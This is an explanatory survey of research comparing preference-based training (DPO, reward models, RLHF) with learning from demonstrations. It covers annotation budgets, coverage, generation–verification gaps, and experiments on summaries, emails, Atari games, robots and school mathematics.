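In the reward-model route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst as a pair. This is called online DPO, while training on the original pairs is called offline DPO. Both routes used the same optimiser, settings, human labels and starting model, so only the pairs differed.

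With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, even though the researchers had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above previously reported results. The advantage remained when they measured the training objective itself instead of the win rate. Online DPO also improved a policy that offline DPO had already trained, and it improved it more than a second pass of offline DPO did.

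### Fresh samples, wider data and better generalisation

One explanation is that feedback on the policy's own outputs is more useful than feedback on others. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels are only guesses based on the old comparisons. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling.

Redundant samples might still make the problem easier to solve, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the data for online DPO by adding posts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate barely rose. The extra samples therefore added little, though the first batch may still have mattered. Both routes used DPO, so a better optimiser can't explain the difference between them.

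Reward models might instead make better use of varied data. The original comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset using only the SFT model's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still improved a policy trained with offline DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. The researchers found this unsurprising, since the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries. But it suggests that part of the original gap came from a mismatch between the old comparisons and the policy, because online DPO's advantage when starting from the SFT model disappeared once offline DPO's data also came from the policy.

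Reward models also predict preferences better. On unseen comparisons, the standard reward model beat one built from a policy's log-probabilities, and subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, as DPO does, made the predictions even worse. The more accurate models were also better at picking a good summary from many candidates. These results don't explain why the standard reward model predicts better, since all three models had the same starting point and training data.

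### Coverage

DPO might also fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed this using *coverage*, which describes how well the data represent the outputs a policy might produce. Suppose the comparisons use outputs sampled from the reference model. A policy $\pi$ has coverage $C$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

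If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, each method's shortfall is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For DPO, $C$ must hold for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. For RLHF, $C$ only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so it can be much smaller.

The difference arises because RLHF measures its KL penalty on the policy's own outputs. If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's divergence from the reference model cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. DPO's penalty acts only on outputs in the dataset. In Yin and colleagues' example, this let an answer nobody had judged end up with 80% of the probability.

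Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. On the Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. HyPO has no reward model, so an easily learned reward cannot explain these gains. But its win rates were still lower than those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model.

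Swamy and colleagues therefore think coverage is only part of the explanation. They also note that their two routes used the same regulariser. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because DPO's penalty controls the policy better when the pairs come from the policy itself.

### How much better data can do

DPO doesn't account for answers missing from its data, which suggests that adding better ones should help, as Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on the *Tulu 3* project's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, using length-corrected scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. The model scored 12.7 before DPO. Training on pairs of the worst available answers and slightly better ones raised the score to 25.8, while pairing the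 worst answers with the best ones raised it to 36.5 instead.

The quality of the preferred answer mattered more than the quality gap between the two answers. Better preferred answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while widening the gap added only about 1 point when the preferred answers were held constant. Geng and colleagues, who started from the same model, found little benefit from improving preferred answers beyond the model's own level. However, they averaged over 11 benchmarks, and Pan and colleagues' gains were also smaller on mathematics and general knowledge than on chat.

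Mixing in 10% on-policy data raised the chat score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. The choice of pairs to label also matters. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) generated many answers and labelled only the most informative pairs, which let DPO learn more from the same number of labels. Neither study tested DPO against a reward model, but both suggest that results from a poorly chosen dataset can understate how well DPO can work.

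Better data may narrow the gap but not close it. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of sampling, labelling and DPO consistently beat offline DPO. Separate preference models also classified the generated samples more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did.

The gap can be smaller in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) compares ways of training models to judge code. Online reinforcement learning beat DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.7 at 14 billion, measured by how well the trained judges picked the best of several programs. Unlike in the summary experiments, sampling added information here, because a verifier could supply correct labels for fresh samples. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a gap measured on small Pythia models would be as large in today's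 systems.

### A simpler thing to learn

Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy, so fewer comparisons are enough to learn it. They argue that this can hold even when the two models are the same size. Their hypothesis applies the classical argument for inverse reinforcement learning to preferences.

A reward model scores a finished summary, but a policy must choose the first word before the rest exists. Under the RLHF objective, the value of a next token $a$ after the text so far is

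$$q(a) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big],$$

where the average runs over the ways the reference model might complete the text after $a$. DPO's policy has to represent these values, which combine the reward with the reference model's habits. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

On this account, the reward model narrows the search. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions when these fit the data, so the fitted reward is likely to be simple. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for this reward, while DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, direct training would give the same result as RLHF if one could restrict it to policies optimal for simple rewards. The only practical way they know to do that is to train a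 reward model first.

They also found signs that judging summaries is relatively simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as one the policy's size, and a much larger one did no better.

Shi and colleagues proved that learning a reward model can be easier than training directly with DPO, even when both methods use equally large models. In their example, an output has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The reward model's squared error can shrink as $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than $d/n$ once $n$ is large. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, these rates are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$.

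The faster rate requires an estimator that explicitly searches for a few relevant features, and the computationally efficient version of that estimator has a weaker guarantee. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither version. But when Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

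### Removing the generation–verification gap

If the hypothesis is right, a reward model's advantage should disappear when judging outputs is no easier than producing them. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries and GPT-4o provided the preferences. Summaries this short leave almost no later text to plan for, so the best policy follows nearly directly from the reward. Online DPO improved the win rate of a policy already trained with offline DPO by only about 1%.

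They then returned to longer summaries but defined quality by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Scoring summaries perfectly would require knowing the reference summary for every post, and copying that reference would produce a perfect answer. Online DPO brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

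The hypothesis correctly predicted both results, but other explanations might have too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage account would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the reference summaries and may have predicted the scores badly, in which case it would not help, however hard the summaries were to write.

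Both tests also started from a policy trained with offline DPO, whereas the 10 to 12 points came from runs that started from the SFT model, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The hypothesis also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the policy directly. In the experiments, the gap stayed about the same as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close, which leaves this prediction untested. They say they failed to falsify their hypothesis, but don't claim to have ruled out every other cause.

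### Judging without being able to produce

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account. They asked whether DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the same model must also learn to generate good answers. They proved that the model can learn to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without learning to generate correct ones. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still produce a correct answer only about once in 45 million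 attempts.

The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward then ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, although the model never produced a valid route. A separate reward model ranked 98.0% correctly.

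Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the implicit reward's sensitivity to exact wording. They trained both kinds of reward to score answers that agreed with a statement above answers that disagreed, then paraphrased the answers. The separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward got about 2% right. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to reflect meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training can raise the score of one answer while lowering that of another with the same meaning.

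The table shows average accuracy after training on general chat preferences, across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row contradicts the idea that separate reward models always generalise better. The results also weaken one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence, since a policy can be inaccurate as a judge for reasons other than the difficulty of generation. But Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better *policies* than DPO. A model can rank routes perfectly and still never find one, so its accuracy as a judge doesn't establish that it is a good policy.

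### Learning to judge before learning to answer

A model can learn to check a fact before it can state it, even though both seem to need the same knowledge. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, with ten differently worded sentences for each. They then asked the models either to state the fact or to say whether a suggested answer was correct. The models consistently learned to check the facts before they could state them. The gap usually closed with more training, though one small model never closed it.

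This supports the idea that judging can take less data than producing, even when a model learns both skills from the same sentences. But Davidson and colleagues did not train reward models on preferences. They also distinguish three kinds of gap between judging and producing: factual gaps, computational gaps, as with Hamiltonian cycles, and aesthetic gaps, which would include much of what makes a summary good. A finding about one kind may not apply to the others.

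The results also show how a judge can go wrong. After training on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old as correct. A reward model with the same flaw would give an outdated answer a full score.

The judge's ability also matters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to evaluate its own answers. The model barely improved as a judge, and using its judgements as the reward did not improve the policy. The same training made a 32-billion-parameter model about 10% more accurate as a judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy had been enough for summaries, but these harder problems required a judge more capable than the model it was judging.

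## Which signal gives more for the same annotation effort?

The experiments in the last section took a set of comparisons as given, but a developer with a limited budget first has to decide which labels to buy. Demonstrations usually take longer to produce than comparisons, so a method that needs fewer labels can still take more hours or cost more money.

### Splitting a fixed number of labels

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, carried out more than 1,000 training runs to find the best split between demonstrations and preferences. Each run divided a budget of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO, and both counted equally toward the budget. The main starting points were the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which the researchers trained separately for summarization, general helpfulness, following precise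 instructions and school mathematics.

Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, mixtures did better, often with about three preference pairs for every demonstration. Choosing a good split could help as much as having several times more data. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. In mathematics, however, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

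The mathematics comparison also favours demonstrations. GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in the preference pairs, and GPT-4o judged them. Each demonstration therefore passed on some of a much stronger model's ability, while the pairs could do so only through their labels.

### Why DPO needs some demonstrations first

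Spending the whole budget on preference pairs worked badly. Applying DPO directly to the smaller base models brought little or no improvement on any task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did improve at summaries and instruction following once there was enough data, but only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this difficulty with training on preferences alone the *cold-start problem*. Reinforcement learning with a verifier can have a similar problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations, and training on those first, raised results by 15–20% on benchmarks such as GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

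One test question shows what goes wrong. Two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table describes how versions of the 8-billion-parameter model answered.

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "$200", with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracted the five dollars and got $94 |
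| 10,000 preference pairs | Numbered lines that repeated the same meaningless sum |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | Clear steps and the right answer |

The base model often answers in a word or a phrase, even when the prompt asks for numbered steps. DPO penalises large changes from this model, and that penalty works against making step-by-step answers common. A short round of SFT changes the reference model, so DPO starts from a model that already uses the right format, and the pairs can correct its mistakes. When the researchers weakened the penalty by lowering $\beta$, DPO without demonstrations did slightly better in mathematics. This fits the explanation, but the gain was too small to make up for the missing demonstrations.

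How they made the pairs probably added to the problem. Both answers in each mathematics pair came from a model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so both would usually have shown their working. Such a pair shows which worked solution is better, but not that a worked solution is better than a bare guess. The base model's usual answer was therefore much like the third answer in Yin and colleagues' example, which nobody had judged. Even the runs described as having no demonstrations used pairs that had taken 1,000 demonstrations to produce.

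### What a dollar buys

Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each of its preference labels. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference. Training cost little by comparison, since one hour on a rented graphics processor, at about $1.75, was enough for 10,000 examples.

They then recalculated their results with demonstrations costing anywhere from a fifth to ten times as much as preferences. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than preferences. In most other cases, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations and spend the rest on preferences.

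Who provides the labels can affect their price far more than the type of label does. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human preference data with synthetic data, for which one language model wrote the answers and another judged them. They estimated that a human pair costs $1.30. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

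The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the full pairs. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tried both, up to $1,000. It improved the models quickly and then stopped helping. Human data beat the best synthetic result only on helpfulness, in two of the three models, with a budget of $13,000, and it never caught up on summaries. Small amounts of human data could even do harm. For one Qwen model, 230 human pairs cut the win rate on summaries from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally worked less well than using the better source alone.

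A language model also judged the results, and this may have favoured data labelled by a language model. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions on each task and agreed with it 66% to 78% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. Human data could also be poor. One human dataset inferred preferences from Reddit comment scores, and training on it made all three models worse.

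In one case, judging cost far more than writing. A small model wrote the conversations and both candidate answers for about 106,000 helpfulness pairs, at a cost of about $16. A larger model then voted 32 times on each pair, which cost $1,053. Demonstrations written by the small model would have been much cheaper than these preferences, but no better than the small model's own answers.

### Four demonstrations or 500 comparisons

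These budgets are for training a model on a general skill. Someone who wants a model to write emails in their own style has a narrower target and much less patience. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO (demonstration iterated task optimization) for this case. As described in the first section, DITTO trains with DPO on pairs that rank a user's demonstrations above the model's own attempts. It starts with brief SFT on the demonstrations and then works in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new outputs, which DITTO also ranks above outputs from earlier versions of the policy.

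Only 10% of the pairs compare two of the model's own outputs, and ranking them relies on the policy improving in every round, which the method does not guarantee. The reference model stays fixed after the initial SFT. Updating it in each round, as SPIN does, lowered the win rate in tests from 70.1% to 45.8%, probably because the model overfitted to so few examples. Generating all the outputs at the start, instead of in every round, also lowered the win rate, to 57.3%.

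To compare the two signals, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of outputs. DPO on pairs sampled from the original model never matched DITTO with the four demonstrations. Even when the model was fine-tuned on the demonstrations before it generated the pairs, DPO with 500 pairs still fell short of DITTO.

The likely reason resembles the cold-start problem. Two generic emails may differ only in ways unrelated to how this person writes, so choosing between them reveals little about the person's style. In the delta learning experiments, by contrast, pairs of weak answers could still indicate what would make an answer better.

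This comparison measures effort in labels, not time. At half a minute per pair, judging 500 pairs of emails would take over four hours, probably much longer than writing or editing four emails. But the evidence comes from one person, who helped design the method and had already written down what the ideal outputs looked like. Someone who recognises good emails but struggles to write them might get more from comparisons.

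A study with 16 other people supports DITTO, though it did not repeat the test against human comparisons. Each person supplied four demonstrations, usually by editing drafts from GPT-4, and then compared outputs without knowing which method produced each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, while SFT on the same demonstrations won 55.5%. GPT-4 with prompts that the participants had written and refined won 46.9%.

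DITTO needs a model that already follows instructions, because a handful of demonstrations can't teach both that skill and a personal style. Specialising also made some of the trained models refuse to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code". The researchers dealt with this by sending such requests to the original model.

### Hours of play and hours of judging

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured effort in hours. The policy first imitated an expert game tester, then was trained against a reward model based on comparisons between 1.7-second clips of its play. At 750 comparisons an hour, the full set of 6,800 would take a person about nine hours. The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game, so they added at most about 15% to that time.

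Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but the effect varied greatly between games. The table gives average scores with all 6,800 comparisons. For the last column, the researchers also labelled clips from the demonstrations as better than the policy's first attempts.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
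|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely earns anything. If the policy makes no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, its clips all look equally bad and the labeller has no reason to prefer one. Demonstrations get the policy to places where some attempts go better than others. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. Adding about 1,000 comparisons to demonstrations also beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

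Erdem Bıyık and colleagues recommend the same order for robots that infer a person's reward function from both signals. Demonstrations come first and narrow down the possible reward functions. The robot then asks for comparisons that distinguish between the remaining ones. These questions are more useful after the demonstrations because the robot can tailor them to what it has already learned.

A program can also use demonstrations to make the comparisons in place of people, as Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) showed in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*. They began with simulated robots that succeeded about 40% of the time and recorded 500 further attempts at each task. Their program measured how far each segment of an attempt advanced through the stages of a demonstration and, in each pair, labelled the segment that made more progress as preferred.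 They then trained the policy on these pairs with a DPO-like loss. The table shows success rates by the number of demonstrations in the training data.

| Task | Before this training | No demonstrations | 40 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 44% | 33% | 95% | 97% |
| Move a can to a bin | 43% | 65% | 88% | 89% |
| Fit a nut on a rod | 39% | 51% | 57% | 72% |

Forty demonstrations were nearly as good as 120 for the two simpler tasks, but not for fitting the nut, which requires precision. Even in the column with no demonstrations, the program used between 10 and 40 of them as references for its labels. In a separate test on lifting the cube and fitting the nut, using more than 10 to 20 references helped little.

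Luu and colleagues also tried the method on a large pretrained robot model, with only five demonstrations and 20 recorded attempts for each of ten tasks. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Copying the demonstrations and the successful attempts raised it to only 64.8%, even though that method required knowing which attempts had succeeded. The labelling is based on the assumption that good behaviour moves steadily towards the goal, so it could penalise a robot for a necessary step back.

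### Three signals in one edit

When a user corrects a writing assistant's draft, they produce both kinds of label without being asked. The corrected text is a demonstration, and the user evidently prefers it to the draft. The amount of editing is a third signal, which a model can learn to predict and a policy can learn to reduce. All three signals come from the same edits, so they take the same effort to collect. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out how many edits are enough to learn from each signal.

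Their theory assumes that users tend to change worse text into better text, in proportions that make the resulting preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that a user turns any draft into the best possible answer with a probability of at least $\gamma$. Let $D$ be the distance between the assistant's original outputs and the ideal ones, and $|\Pi|$ the number of available policies. With $n$ edits, SFT's shortfall is at most of order

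$$\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,D, \qquad\text{where } n \sim \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}.$$

More edits reduce $\epsilon$ but not the second term, because SFT trains the model to produce the edited text, including any flaws users left in it. If $D$ is 0.5, the second term is 0.05 when users reach the ideal answer 90% of the time and 0.45 when they reach it 10% of the time.

DPO's guarantee doesn't have this second term, because an edit can show the right direction even if the user stops early. But DPO may need many more edits:

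$$n \sim \frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(-V)^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $C$ is small when the pairs cover the relevant outputs well, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve, and $V$ is twice the largest implicit reward a policy can assign. If that reward is 2.5, $V$ is 5 and the slope there is about 0.007, so dividing by its square multiplies the requirement by about 23,000. For a learned cost, the number of edits depends on how well the original drafts cover good answers and on how complicated the cost function is.

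Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT suits cases where users edit thoroughly or the assistant is already close to the ideal, and DPO suits cases where the pairs have good coverage. Learning a cost function is best when neither condition holds, the drafts still cover good answers and the cost function is simple. These conclusions rest on comparing how many edits are guaranteed to be enough for each method. The methods may need far fewer in practice, so the ranking could change.

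The experiments tested SFT and DPO but not the learned cost, which was too difficult to implement. A language model simulated a user with hidden style preferences, and corrected drafts to satisfy either all of those preferences or a random few. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained assistants' outputs, as a fraction of output length.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
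|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did worse when it learned from partial edits, and DPO beat it on both tasks in that setting. On summaries with thorough edits, SFT did far better than DPO, which did worse than no training at all. Policies trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The theory does not describe this repetition, and the researchers had to trim it. Combining the two losses worked very well on summaries but not on emails with partial edits. The user was simulated, so the results don't show how thoroughly real people edit.

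### Why the results differ

The starting model's distance from the goal explains much of the disagreement. A base model that guesses at mathematics questions, or a game policy that never earns a point, produces few outputs worth comparing, which Misra and colleagues call poor coverage. A small number of demonstrations can teach such a model to make plausible attempts, which thousands of comparisons can't easily do. Once it makes them regularly, further demonstrations mostly repeat a format it has already learned, while comparisons can target its remaining mistakes. This may be why the best mixtures in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments included some demonstrations, but not many.

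The breadth of the task affects how soon demonstrations stop helping. One person's writing style varies little between emails, and most of DITTO's improvement came from the first three or four demonstrations. A general assistant has to handle requests that no short list of examples could represent. The finding that four demonstrations beat 500 comparisons is therefore weak evidence about how to train such an assistant, and a budget study on general helpfulness is likewise weak evidence about how to copy one person's style.

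The results also depend on who supplies each signal. Most of the Atari comparisons came from a program that knew the true score and never made a mistake. Human labellers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and did clearly worse than the program in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. In Enduro, the expert demonstrator averaged 641, less than half of what the policy scored from comparisons alone, and adding the expert's 47 minutes of play made the policy worse.

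## Do preferences lose their advantage when answers are simply right or wrong?

Summaries, emails and games allow degrees of success, but the answer to a sum is right or wrong. If every correct answer is as good as any other, copying correct answers might teach a model everything it needs. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this idea early on in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on pairs of good and bad items. The imitation models learned to reproduce the good item and never saw the bad one. The preference models learned to score the good item above the bad one, using the standard reward-model loss. The researchers then measured how well each model ranked new items. For the imitation models, an item's score was its average log-probability per token.

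Preference modelling clearly outperformed learning from demonstrations on three ranked tasks: choosing the better of two summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene (the HellaSwag benchmark), and judging which of two situations is more pleasant. Its lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well on six binary tasks: identifying code that passes its tests, supplying the last word of a passage (Lambada), and four sets of moral judgements, covering common sense, duty, justice and virtue.

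Askell and colleagues found this fairly intuitive. On a ranked task, an imitator must either train on only the best items, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. On a binary task, it can train on all the correct items because they are equally worth copying.

### The code experiment

For the code task, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests from public GitHub repositories. They discarded the original code and kept only each function's opening line and description. Models of up to 13 billion parameters each wrote eight new versions, which the researchers sorted into correct and incorrect using the tests. Because models wrote all the code, a preference model could not succeed just by telling human code from machine code.

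A model then wrote 100 versions of each function in the test set, and both kinds of trained model ranked them. The researchers calculated how often the top-ranked version out of $k$ passed the tests. The preference models did not do significantly better than the imitation models. Some of them did worse when they had more versions to choose from, presumably because a larger set is more likely to include a faulty program that the model overrates.

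### How much of the tie was built in?

The experiment compared only how well the models ranked answers. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with the preference model that guided it, but they did not test this here. Razin and colleagues later showed, in a test with Hamiltonian cycles, that a model can rank answers well without being able to write them.

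Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the imitation models also had a head start. The models' pre-training had included a great deal of Python, and predicting the last word of a passage is almost exactly the pre-training task.

For the moral judgements, the two methods were nearly the same method. Each item had one of two labels, such as "good" or "bad". If the model gives the right label a raw score of $z_1$ and the wrong one $z_2$, and gives no other word any probability, then

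$$-\log P(\text{right label}) = -\log\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}} = -\log\sigma(z_1-z_2).$$

When a question has only two possible answers, demonstrating the right one also rules out the wrong one, so a comparison adds nothing. But a page of algebra can go wrong in many ways, and a correct solution doesn't show which mistakes a particular model tends to make.

The results also provide little evidence on whether it matters that a machine can check the answers, because the tasks weren't grouped that way. Moral judgement tasks counted as binary, even though no program can check them without a person's label. HellaSwag has an answer key but counted as ranked, because the keyed answer is only the most sensible one on offer. Askell and colleagues noted that the line between binary and ranked tasks can be ambiguous, since code either passes its tests or doesn't, but its quality varies by degrees.

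### A trained judge for school mathematics

Earlier in 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had found a large benefit from training a judge on right-or-wrong labels. Their paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K benchmark of 8,500 problems with written solutions. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on the solutions, had it attempt each training problem 100 times, and marked each attempt right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model to predict these marks and called it a verifier, although a learned judge like this is closer to a reward model.

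For each new problem, the first model generated 100 solutions and the judge picked one. The two models, with 6 billion parameters each, slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations. The judge did not help when there were few training problems.

This comparison gave one method 100 attempts and the other a single attempt. Askell and colleagues had both of their methods rank the same kind of samples, which is a fairer test of the training signal. They suggested that their stronger imitation models might explain the different results, and noted that Cobbe and colleagues had used thousands of times less data. Cobbe and colleagues' judge could also rate wrong solutions highly. Its choices improved as the number of solutions rose to 400, then got worse.

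### Training on right and wrong solutions together

Later studies trained the model that writes the answers. For one of the clearest, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model attempt each GSM8K training problem 30 times, then used the answer key to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

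| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the dataset's own solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the correct solutions from the pairs | 65.2% |
| DPO on the pairs | 61.8% |
| DPO plus an SFT term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO plus an SFT term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The first round of the combined method used the same correct solutions as SFT but added incorrect ones, which therefore account for its lead of about 8 points. Doubling the data for SFT raised its accuracy only to 66.9%. Correct answers therefore don't contain everything a model can learn on a binary task.

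The probabilities help explain both failures. SFT made both correct and incorrect solutions more likely, probably because they share a format and many steps. DPO alone widened the gap between them but made the correct solutions less likely, as it did in Yin and colleagues' coding models. Adding the SFT term prevented this. Starting DPO from a model already trained with SFT did not help; it scored 60.3%.

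*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also found gains from repeated rounds of preference training. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 83.9% on GSM8K, 6.4 points above SFT, and 51.2% on the harder MATH benchmark, 5.1 points above SFT.

### Finding the step that went wrong

*MDPO* (2025) points out that the first steps of a solution with a wrong answer are often correct, and that DPO may make those steps less likely along with the mistake. Solutions with right answers can also contain bad steps. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. The model's solution wrongly states that she needs $200 in total, but it doesn't use that figure and correctly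 concludes that she is $5 short. This solution passes a check of its final answer, so SFT on it teaches the model to copy the false step.

Setlur and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training the models further on correct solutions they had written themselves helped as much as doubling the original data. But with many more of these solutions per problem, performance stopped improving or got worse, because too many solutions with bad steps had matched the answer key. Ordinary DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions did no better than SFT.

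They then used a method that locates the mistake:

1. Sample several incorrect solutions to each problem from the SFT model.
2. Restart the model after each step of a solution, and estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer.
3. Cut the solution off at the first step where this chance is lowest.
4. Train with DPO to prefer a correct solution to the cut-off one.

Let $Q_i$ be the chance of success after step $i$. The value of that step, which reinforcement learning researchers call its *advantage*, is

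$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

If a step lowers the model's chance of success from 80% to 10%, its advantage is −0.7. Steps can therefore be better or worse by degrees, even though the final answer is only right or wrong. This means Askell and colleagues' explanation for ranked tasks also applies within a single solution, where SFT trains the model to imitate good and poor steps alike.

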